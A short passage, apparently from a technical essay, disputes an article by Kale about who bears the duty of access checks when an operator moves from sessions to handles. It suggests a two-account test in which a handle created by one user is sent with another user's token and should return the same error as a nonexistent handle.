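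Kale's article is therefore wrong about who had the duty, but it is right that more developers can now make mistakes in carrying it out. An operator who moves from sessions to handles can test for the most likely mistake with two accounts, by creating a handle as Ana and sending it with Ben's token. The connector should return the same error as it would for a handle that never existed.
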